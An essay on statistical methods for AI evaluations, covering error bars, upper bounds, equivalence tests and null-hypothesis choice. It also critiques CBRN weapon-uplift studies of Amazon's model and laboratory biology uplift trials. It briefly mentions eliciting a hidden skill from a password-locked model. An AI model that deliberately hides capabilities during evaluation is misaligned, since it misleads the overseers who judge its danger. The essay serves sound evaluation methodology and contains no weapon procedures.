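Evaluators use statistical tests to ask whether two systems differ on a suite, whether a system's success rate on the suite is below some limit, or whether the suite's results match what would happen in the world. Enough tasks and runs will settle the first two questions, because only sampling error makes their answers uncertain. The answer to the third depends on what the suite leaves out, and evaluators can't test that without data from the world.

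### Do two systems differ on the suite?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same questions. Two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluation results. Published results still rarely included margins of error when *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explained how to calculate them.

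Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen collection of similar questions. If a system answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the typical size of the sampling error is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. In 95% of repeated studies, an interval calculated this way should contain the true value. In Miller's invented example, a model called Dreadnought beats one called Galleon on two of three tests and loses the third, mathematics, by a slightly smaller margin. Sampling error could explain both of Dreadnought's wins, but not Galleon's 2.5-point lead in mathematics, where the test had 5,000 questions and the interval for the lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points.

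Evaluators can compare two systems more precisely by giving both the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each one. A hard question lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out. If the two systems' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them by question halves the variance of the estimated difference.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For 80% power and a 5% rate of false alarms, evaluators need about

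questions = 7.85 × variance of the difference ÷ (smallest difference that matters)²

With a variance of 1/9, which Miller considers reasonable, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. Asking each question several times also helps. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. More than ten answers would help little, because most of the remaining error comes from the choice of questions.

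These formulas fail if the questions come in families, such as ten variants of one hacking puzzle. Like tests with correlated errors, the variants provide less information than ten unrelated puzzles. The correction is also the same, and statisticians call the number they divide by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of questions in each family and r is the correlation between scores within a family. With 200 questions in 20 families of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the suite is as informative as about 54 independent questions. The margin of error on a score of 50% is then about 13 points, compared with 7 if all 200 questions were independent. Adding ten more variants to every family would raise the effective number of questions only from 54 to 60, while adding 20 new families of ten would raise it to 108.

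Miller found a larger effect in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which makes DROP about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The problem seems to have persisted despite his advice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing from the same year in which the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40% to 60% too small.

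*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two meanings of a score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty to the estimate of generalized accuracy.

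To estimate generalized accuracy, they recommend a hierarchical model, which estimates the abilities of many AI models and the difficulties of many questions together. In simplified form,

log-odds of a right answer = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

The statistician assumes that the questions' difficulties follow a common distribution, so results on every question help to estimate it. On three benchmarks and 22 AI models, this method gave narrower margins of error than simpler methods, but it requires more assumptions.

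Evaluators can also use a hierarchical model to tell whether failures come from particular questions or from inconsistency on the same question. NIST reports that a set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. The models answered each table problem more consistently than each argument question, but their success varied more across the table problems. This difference matters for dangerous capabilities because attackers can retry. Retrying doesn't help if a system always solves eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two, but a system that solves every task 80% of the time will almost certainly solve any given task within five attempts.

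### Is the success rate below a limit?

Evaluators who want to rule out a capability may see no successes. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the system's true success rate is certain to be zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that intervals based on such formulas miss the true value far too often when a test has few questions. For right-or-wrong scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which runs from 0 to about 28% after ten failures in ten attempts.

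An exact upper bound is easy to derive. If the true success rate is q, the system will fail n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

For large n, the bound is about 3 ÷ n, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as many runs. The last row comes from *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the formula to limit how often a detector wrongly flags human writing. The paper cautions that the bound does not give the probability that the true rate is below it. Someone who already had strong evidence that the system succeeds 10% of the time could reasonably still believe that after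 59 failures.

The formula also requires independent runs. If 60 failures come from six families of ten tasks, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, they provide about as much information as 16 independent failures, and the bound rises from 5% to roughly 17%. Evaluators must also fix the number of runs in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulated studies in which researchers checked the data 100 times and stopped as soon as an ordinary test gave a significant result. The false positive rate was 37.6%, compared with the test's nominal 5%. A method that allows for repeated checks reduced it to 2.2%.

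A statistical test can't determine what failure rate is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares an acceptable failure rate to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society will tolerate in exchange for mobility. It proposes certifying a system only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than a limit chosen this way.

How much a clean result should change people's opinions depends on which rates they are comparing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a benchmark of 520 prompts and two hypotheses about how often a model gives harmful answers. The evidence depends heavily on how common the harm is:

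| Rates compared | Effect of no harmful answers | Effect of one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | Odds of the lower rate rise 14-fold | Odds of the lower rate rise 7-fold |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | Odds of the lower rate rise 1.3-fold | Odds of the higher rate rise 1.5-fold |

In the first row, even a total of one harmful answer is reassuring, because a model with a 1% rate would give about five. In the second row, neither result is very informative.

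For very rare harms, Kaur concludes that no benchmark of feasible size can provide strong evidence of safety, so evaluators need more discriminating tests. In an invented example, a team of skilled attackers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed campaign raises the odds that a model is safe ninefold. At the rates in the second row, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to raise the odds as much. But if the team succeeded against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than one was before. A high success rate for the attackers therefore doesn't show that their failure would be informative.

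### Does the suite match the world?

A score can have a narrow margin of error and still be misleading. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a benchmark on which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Adding thousands of similar tasks would only make the estimate of this inflated pass rate more precise.

Recent guidance gives evaluators less help with this problem than with sampling error. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a study may estimate an effect well but test the wrong ability, and that the effect may not hold in other settings.

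*Measurement Without Validity* describes a study in which Seshadri and colleagues had AI agents handle retail requests from simulated customers and from real people in four countries. With simulated customers, the agents did worse on hard tasks than they did with real people, and better on moderately difficult ones. Their success rates also varied by up to 9 points depending on which simulator played the customer.

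A system might succeed on 52% of its runs of a test suite but only 50% of its attempts at the real activity. The suite leaves something out, but the gap would change a decision only if the threshold for action lay between 50% and 52%. If evaluators knew the real rate exactly, they would need about 4,900 runs of the suite for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If they had to measure both rates, they would need about 9,800 runs of the suite and as many attempts at the real activity.

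Kydland and Prescott complained about this situation. With 20,000 runs, an ordinary hypothesis test would almost certainly reject this useful suite. With 100 runs, it would fail to detect a gap of 10 points about half the time, so it would often accept a much worse suite. The verdict can depend more on the number of runs than on the quality of the suite. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studied whether language models can report on their own computation, encountered the same problem. With more than 11,000 paired trials, an effect "far too small to matter" would still be statistically significant.

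The remedy there was an equivalence test, which assumes that the gap is large and requires evidence that it is small. Evaluators first choose a margin, such as 5 points. They then use one-sided tests to check two hypotheses, that the suite overstates success by at least 5 points and that it understates success by at least 5 points. Rejecting both at the 5% level is equivalent to finding that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

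The table shows how the two kinds of test treat the suite that is off by 2 points, if evaluators know the real rate.

| Runs of the suite | Chance that an ordinary test detects the gap | Chance that an equivalence test shows it is under 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 0% |
| 400 | 13% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 60% |
| 4,900 | 80% | 99% |
| 20,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With 4,900 runs, evaluators will probably find both that the gap is real and that it is under 5 points, and these findings don't conflict. As with economic models, Kydland and Prescott's complaint applies only to tests of exact equality that use plentiful data. Evaluators can often run a model thousands of times, but trials with people are small, so the greater danger in those trials is missing a gap that matters.

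Evaluators should justify the margin and set it before they see the results. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is only about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead calculated the smallest margin that its data could support. It interprets such a margin as ruling out larger effects, but not as showing that the remaining effect is negligible, and calls a result inconclusive when the margin is too wide to be useful.

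An equivalence test can also help researchers decide whether to accept a substitute measure. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes collecting answers from both people and a language model, and accepting the model as a substitute only if it passes an equivalence test. For a biology benchmark, researchers would compare the uplift it predicts with the uplift measured in a laboratory trial. If the trial is small, its sampling error may be larger than any useful equivalence margin, and adding questions to the benchmark would not reduce that error.

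### Who chooses the null hypothesis?

In a hypothetical uplift trial with 50 people in each group, five people succeed without the AI system and ten succeed with it. The estimated uplift is therefore 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +24 points. Experts in this example have agreed that an uplift of 20 points would be dangerous.

The trial's data can lead to opposite verdicts, depending on the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is "no uplift", the data don't reject it, and a developer may report finding no significant uplift. If it is "an uplift of at least 20 points", the data don't reject that either, so the system still counts as dangerous. Neither verdict has much support, because the result is about as probable with an uplift of 20 points as with none (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

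With about 155 people in each group and a true uplift of 10 points, a one-sided test at the 5% level would have an 80% chance of rejecting each null hypothesis. Rejecting both would show that the system helps, but by less than the dangerous amount.

The choice of null hypothesis also affects how much evidence developers have reason to collect. A developer that wants to release a system can benefit from a small trial if the null hypothesis is "no uplift", because small trials seldom reject the null. If the null hypothesis is "dangerous uplift", the developer needs a trial large enough to reject it, though this need not be prohibitively large. If the system gives no uplift and 10% of people succeed in both groups, a trial with 50 people in each group would reject "dangerous uplift" more than nine times in ten.

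For severe harms, there is a strong case for assuming dangerous uplift by default, because wrongly clearing a system would do far more harm than wrongly restricting it. The people who bear the risk have at least as good a claim to choose the default as the developer does. Assuming no dangerous uplift makes more sense when a researcher wants to announce a newly discovered danger, since the researcher is then the one making the claim.

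*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state in the abstract whether a trial aims to show that one condition is better than another, no worse, or equivalent. Where they expect little or no effect, it suggests an equivalence test. It also recommends that they fix thresholds for practical importance in advance, calculate the sample size, and report effect sizes with 95% intervals. If a trial reports an effect of 10 points with an interval from −4 to 24, readers can see that it ruled out neither zero effect nor an effect of 20 points.

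The choice of default hypothesis matters, especially at a strict significance level such as 0.005 for new causal claims. If an AI system raises success from 10% to 30%, a trial with 50 people in each group has about a 70% chance of rejecting "no uplift" at the customary 0.05 level, but only about a 40% chance at 0.005. At the stricter level, anyone who treated a failure to reject as evidence of safety would miss this dangerous system about 60% of the time.

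Corrections for multiple comparisons also depend on the default assumption. If a harmless system takes 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold for each test to 0.25%. This reduces false alarms but makes real dangers harder to detect.

Evaluators don't need this correction if they assume a system is dangerous and clear it only when it passes every test. Suppose the system is dangerous in only one of the 20 ways tested. It can be released by mistake only if it passes the test for that danger, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other 19 tests can't raise that chance, but they can make it harder for a harmless system to be cleared.

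### Would the test have found the error?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo offers a standard that applies to all three questions. She argues that passing a test is good evidence for a claim only if the test is severe, meaning that it would probably have exposed the error if the claim were false.

A system with a 5% success rate on a test suite would fail ten runs in a row 60% of the time, so ten straight failures are not a severe test of the claim that a system's success rate on the suite is below 5%. It would fail 59 runs in a row only about 5% of the time, so 59 straight failures are a severe test of that claim.

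The same 59 failures may be no test of whether the system would help a real attacker. If the system needs a search engine to succeed and the suite doesn't provide one, it will fail every run, however useful it would be to an attacker who has one. More runs of the same test can't reveal this error, but evaluators could look for it by repeating the runs with a search engine.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* checks its method by comparing two samples from the same model, where any apparent change must be a false alarm. It adapts an earlier method by Kaplan, which also used positive controls, meaning cases with a known effect, to show whether the method can detect an effect at all. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, people who can already do the tasks could serve as a positive control if they had the same tools and time limit as the system. If they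 fail too, the system's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

A positive control can only detect the errors it was chosen to expose. For example, recovering a hidden skill from a password-locked model would show that the elicitation method can work, but not that the tasks resemble an attack on a defended network.

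## What happens when one study uses both a significance test and historical frequencies?

In July 2026, Amazon and a contractor, Nemesys Insights, published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which judged one AI model by both methods. Non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, with or without the model's help, and experts rated the plans. The researchers used significance tests to check whether the model improved the plans. They also compared the experts' estimates of success with records of real plots.

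Gupta and colleagues don't name the pre-release model they tested, but it was probably Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Nemesys study of that model that had nearly 800 participants and also found uplift only for radiological weapons. Nemesys had assessed an earlier Amazon model by having three experts score its answers to 120 prompts, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). That method couldn't measure uplift, because no one attempted the task without the model.

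### Three groups of planners

More than 2,000 people registered for the study, and 527 produced usable plans. Most had taken a relevant college course, but none had a degree in the subject. The researchers excluded people with more training because they could plan an attack without a model. SecureBio, by contrast, expects the first attackers who use AI to be people who were already almost capable of an attack.

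The researchers divided the participants for each type of weapon into three groups of 35 to 49.

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Writes a plan with internet search | Revises the plan with the model |
| B | Writes a plan with internet search | Does not take part |
| C | Writes a plan with the model | Does not take part |

Gupta and colleagues measured how much the model helps someone write a plan from scratch by comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B. They measured how much it helps someone revise a plan by comparing group A's second-day plans with the same people's first-day plans.

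The revision comparison has no proper control, because nobody revised a plan without the model. If the plans improved on the second day, the cause could be the model or four more hours of work. Bringing group B back with only internet search would have separated the two.

The comparison of plans written from scratch depends on the groups being similar at the start. Gupta and colleagues call their study a randomised trial in a table comparing it with earlier studies, but in describing their method they say only that they tried to balance experience with language models across the groups. *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* (Schoenen, Heussen and colleagues, 2024) shows that false positives increase if organisers can predict the next assignment and steer stronger participants into the treatment group. Steering them into the control group would instead hide uplift.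 There is no sign that either happened here, but a clear account of random assignment would make both possibilities easier to dismiss.

At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or security rated each plan, without knowing whether its author had used the model. They scored each stage on criteria such as accuracy and completeness. They also estimated the probability that the whole plan would deliver the weapon and the probability that it would cause mass casualties, which the study defined as at least 100.

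### Two criteria for the same plans

Uplift studies usually rely on expert ratings or significance tests. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that they do so because nobody has reliable risk estimates for such rare and severe events. Gupta and colleagues used ratings and tests for their first criterion, "material uplift", and added historical records for their second, "reliability".

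The model gives material uplift if it raises at least one of the experts' scores by an amount that is statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and is at least 10% of the scale, which is 10 percentage points for a probability. Both conditions have to hold for writing from scratch and for revising.

To assess reliability, the researchers considered only the plans that people had made with the model. They averaged the technical experts' and security experts' probability estimates separately and used the lower average. The model meets the reliability criterion if that average exceeds a threshold based on how often real plots succeeded.

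| Weapon | Material uplift? | Estimated chance of delivery (threshold) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

Only the radiological results met both criteria. The chemical results showed no material uplift but exceeded one of the two historical thresholds, and the biological and nuclear results exceeded neither. For nuclear weapons, "delivery" means obtaining and smuggling the material.

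Gupta and colleagues also checked whether experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in at least 10% of cases, and whether people received interactive technical instruction in more than 70%. The model passed both checks for all four types of weapon, so neither check helped to distinguish between the types. The second was particularly easy to pass because a conversation counted as instruction if one reply contained a word from each of two lists, such as "steps" and "gram".

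### The model has to help in two ways

Drug regulators sometimes require a treatment to improve two outcomes. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* points out that if a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each improvement and the outcomes are independent, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. This requirement protects patients by making a useless drug harder to approve, but a similar rule in Amazon's study makes a dangerous model harder to detect.

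The two comparisons aren't independent, because both use group A's first-day plans. If those plans happen to be poor, both gains will look larger. With equal groups and a correlation of 0.5 between a person's scores on the two days, this overlap raises the chance of detecting both gains only from 64% to about 66%.

The Bonferroni correction lowers the chance further. Gupta and colleagues need it because they accept a gain on any one of the scores. Each stage of a plan receives five scores and the whole plan receives four, so a plan with five stages receives 29 scores.

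Suppose the model raises one of those scores by half a standard deviation and each group has 45 people. The comparison of plans written from scratch would detect the increase about 78% of the time without correcting for the 29 scores, but only about 35% of the time with the correction. If a model improves many scores, the study has more chances to detect an effect, so it would be less likely to miss one overall than these figures suggest.

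For the same effect size, *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials* recommends 64 people per group if a trial has one main outcome and 83 if it has to show an effect on two. Amazon's groups were smaller, although combining groups A and B made up some of the difference.

Requiring a dangerous model to help in both ways also seems unjustified. An attacker who gets a good plan from the model at the start doesn't need its help with revisions. Gupta and colleagues found that the two effects could have opposite signs, and they warn that measuring only one could be misleading. But under their rule, a large gain in writing plans from scratch doesn't count unless the model also improves existing plans. They defend the rule as protection against statistical noise, but they could have got that protection by requiring stronger evidence from either comparison.

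The minimum gain of 10 percentage points causes another problem when success is unlikely. Technical experts gave the biological plans made with the model a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if the plans made without it had no chance, the gain on that score would be only 2.6 points. The model could therefore have made success ten times as likely without meeting the requirement. Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio measure of uplift would have shown such an increase. Gupta and colleagues could still have detected the model's help through other scores, such as accuracy.

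### Comparing imagined attacks with real ones

Most of the historical thresholds come from a database of plots by terrorists and other non-state groups, introduced in *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019). Gupta and colleagues counted the plots in which someone apparently intended to release a chemical, biological or radiological agent, and left out the vaguest cases.

| Weapon | Plots counted | Plots in which someone used the agent | Plots behind the mass-casualty threshold |
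|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 with 100 or more casualties (3%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 4 with 10 or more casualties (4%) |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 1 with 50 casualties (2%) |

The nuclear threshold comes from 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of dangerous nuclear material. The authorities recovered the material in 19 cases, so at most four (17%) succeeded.

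Some of these counts are very small. With 3 successes in 42 plots, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 1.5% to 19.5%. The experts' estimate of 23% is above this interval, so sampling error in the threshold doesn't explain the radiological result. The interval for the nuclear threshold runs from about 5% to 39%, which includes the estimate of 8%. The nuclear result is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the underlying rate could be lower than the estimate.

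No biological or radiological plot in the records caused 100 casualties, so Gupta and colleagues based those two thresholds on smaller attacks. If they had used the recorded frequency of zero, any estimate above zero would have exceeded it. Their choice makes little difference for biological weapons, because with no successes in 89 plots the 95% upper bound is about 3.3%, which is also above the estimate of 2.6%.

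The choice of the lower average matters more. Security experts put the chance of mass casualties from the biological plans at 19.6%, while technical experts put it at 2.6%. The average of the two, about 11%, would have exceeded the threshold. A good reason to use the lower figure is that a security expert may miss a technical mistake that would ruin the plan. But both groups were estimating the same probability, and a sevenfold disagreement suggests that neither figure is precise.

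A larger problem is that the thresholds describe what happened in real plots, while the estimates are opinions about plans that nobody carried out. In the records, 11 of the 214 chemical attacks, or 5%, caused at least 100 casualties. The technical experts gave the study's chemical plans an 11% chance of delivery and an 11% chance of mass casualties, which implies that almost every attack that reached its target would cause mass casualties. The experts may have overestimated the harm, or the difference may arise because every plan in the study aimed for 100 casualties, while many real attackers aimed for fewer. In either case, the fact that the chemical plans exceeded the 3% threshold is weak evidence of danger.

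The thresholds also don't account for what people can do without the model. If people can write a plan that exceeds them using only internet search, a model that adds nothing will meet the reliability criterion. But a model that raised non-experts' chance of delivering a chemical weapon from 5% to 50% would fall short of the 55% threshold, which is that high because so many real plotters have managed to use a chemical agent. The main advantage of the material-uplift criterion is that it includes a comparison with people who lack the model.

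A historical frequency also depends on whose plots the researchers count. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a later version of the database with 593 events, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Only 9% of events involving right-wing groups or individuals reached that stage, compared with 68% of left-wing ones. At least 43% of the attacks took place during an insurgency, whereas most participants in Amazon's study had to plan as a lone attacker. The database also relies entirely on public sources, so it probably omits plots that people quietly abandoned, which would make attackers look more successful than they are.

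*From Factors to Actors* (Breiger, Pinson and Ackerman, 2016) had already said that such events are hard to treat as a sample from one homogeneous population. Gary Ackerman helped to create the database and also co-wrote the July study. Only just over half of the events in the database had its highest credibility rating at the time of the 2016 paper.

The records could help more if researchers used them to calibrate the experts' estimates. The experts would read descriptions of past plots with the outcomes removed, and estimate each plot's chance of success. If only 7% of the plots they rated at 23% had succeeded, researchers could treat a rating of 23% for a new plan as roughly 7%. Many records may lack the detail this requires, and the experts might recognise famous cases. Without such a check, Gupta and colleagues had to rely on experts whose accuracy they hadn't measured.

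### How strong is the radiological result?

The radiological finding is the study's strongest, because both criteria support it and the estimates exceed the thresholds by a wide margin. But both criteria use the same experts' opinions of the same plans. If experts overrate well-organised plans, and the model helps people organise their plans, the error will affect both criteria.

According to the written results, the model significantly improved the technical scores of radiological plans written from scratch, but the results don't mention an improvement in revised plans, which the rule for material uplift also requires. Technical experts gave the plans written from scratch with the model a 28% chance of delivery and the revised plans a 17% chance.

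The paper contains several smaller inconsistencies. It reports 67 experts, but its separate panel counts add up to 78. The figures would match if the same 11 people made up both the radiological and nuclear panels, which Gupta and colleagues say largely overlapped. The group sizes add up to 531 participants, not the stated 527. A note under the main results gives 70% as the threshold for reliability, but that threshold is for the check on interactive instruction. A reader who applied it to reliability would conclude that even the radiological plans had fallen far short.

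Krishna and colleagues report that Nova 2.0 Lite remained "below the overall CBRN threshold" despite the radiological uplift. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* bases that threshold on material uplift over public tools, and Krishna and colleagues say that a model crosses it by enabling a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy "a CBRN weapon", which includes a radiological one. Under Gupta and colleagues' rule, a model gives uplift if it exceeds all their criteria for model capability, and the radiological results did. Neither paper explains why negative results for three types of weapon should outweigh a positive result for the fourth.

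Amazon had a stake in the result because it was testing its own model before release. Krishna and colleagues call Nemesys's study independent, but Nemesys staff also helped write the criteria and the paper. Amazon still published an unfavourable finding and acted on it by adding training data and strengthening its content filters. Gupta and colleagues say the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it, but they give no figures for the retest.

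Gupta and colleagues consider the lack of real attempts their most fundamental limitation, which no ethical study could remove. They also expect to revise their scoring rules and thresholds as models improve. Because expert ratings are expensive, they suggest that AI systems could rate the plans first and experts could check the scores, provided that researchers compare those scores with ratings made entirely by people.

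## Do biology evaluations predict what people achieve in a laboratory?

The experts in Amazon's study rated plans that nobody carried out. Other researchers have put novices in laboratories, some with AI models and some with only the internet, and counted how many in each group succeeded. The models had done well on written biology tests, so the results show what high scores on those tests meant for laboratory work, at least for models from 2024 and 2025.

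### What the written tests cover

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers the practical problems virologists run into when experiments go wrong. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new AI model, says that the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Of the VCT's 279 questions, 172 need images. Virologists answered 21.1% of the text-only questions correctly.

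That score understates what the virologists know. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, each question lists four to ten statements, and a person must pick all the true ones. If mistakes are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time will get only 24% of five-statement questions entirely right.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests general biology research skills, such as reading figures, working with DNA sequences and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions, which Epoch AI compares to a science quiz. WMDP was designed partly to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models.

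Epoch AI considers the VCT much more informative about biological risk than the other two. The VCT's questions are meant to have answers that can't be looked up, and they draw on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and seldom write down. LAB-Bench relies on published information. It tests troubleshooting with public protocols that have had errors inserted, but nobody knows how closely these resemble the errors people make, and an attacker could read the correct protocol.

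In June 2025, Epoch AI thought a low score on such tests was a good sign and a high score was highly ambiguous. Models already scored close to the maximum on most of the public tests, and the best had outscored the virologists on the VCT.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the six sets of written questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, mostly did one long computing task each, either with models or without. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

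| Task | Internet only | With models | Experts with internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Questions on work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Breaking a gene into fragments, by computer | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not reported |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not reported |

Zhang and colleagues report that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. They also write that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate overall, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But they label the interval an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the success rates.

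All-or-nothing marking inflates this ratio. If every VCT question had five statements, a score of 5.1% would correspond to judging 55% of statements correctly, hardly better than guessing, and a score of 27.7% to judging 77% correctly. The models would then have multiplied the novices' score by more than five, but their accuracy on individual statements by only 1.4.

The long virology task was an exception, because models made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the scientific paper that describes the method, so nobody had to search for it. They suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having a model. The comparison is also flawed because they accidentally left out part of the instructions. But if they are right about the effect of providing the paper, much of the uplift on the other tasks may have come from help in finding information.

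### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public trial of this question in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them internet access and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and blocked AI tools for the other 76. They chose the models for their high scores on tests including the VCT, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

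The participants got goals but no instructions. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three.

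| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, however, the difference in growing cells was significant at the 5% level (80% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, P = 0.025). This is modest evidence, because the researchers tested four tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, and because excluding people who dropped out can make randomly assigned groups less alike.

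### Is this evidence that models don't help?

The difference in the main outcome is −1.4 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 points. The usual 95% interval therefore runs from about −9 to +6 points. Hong and colleagues use a method better suited to small counts and get −9.9 to +6.9.

A gain of 6 percentage points from a starting point of 6.6% would nearly double the number of people who succeed. If a thousand people tried to make a weapon, that relative increase would matter more than the absolute one.

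The main outcome is only weak evidence against a doubling of the success rate. Even when each hypothesis is paired with the success rate without models that best fits the data, the observed counts are only about 2.6 times as probable if models have no effect as if they double the success rate. With this likelihood ratio, someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the trial should still give the doubling a 28% chance afterwards. The trial is stronger evidence against a tripling, with a likelihood ratio of about 7.

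The result also contradicts the researchers' expectations. They had planned for 18.8% of people to succeed without models and 40.4% with them. In a companion survey, experts and practised forecasters predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. Both predicted gains are above the top of the interval.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model, the kind NIST recommends for benchmark scores, to the results on all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI models multiply success on a typical new task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI models help at all.

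This is the better of the two estimates, because it uses far more successes. But Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The ratio also mixes easy tasks with hard ones. On a task that 78% of people complete without models, a model could multiply the success rate by at most about 1.3.

### Smaller trials and trials with experts

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) studied ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Their task was to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

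Three people with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one without it. After two attempts, four people with the model and three without it had finished, and a chemical analysis found the protein in three of the four cases and two of the three. If the model made no difference, a gap at least as large as four to three would still occur by chance half the time. The experts on hand also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably hid some of any difference the model made.

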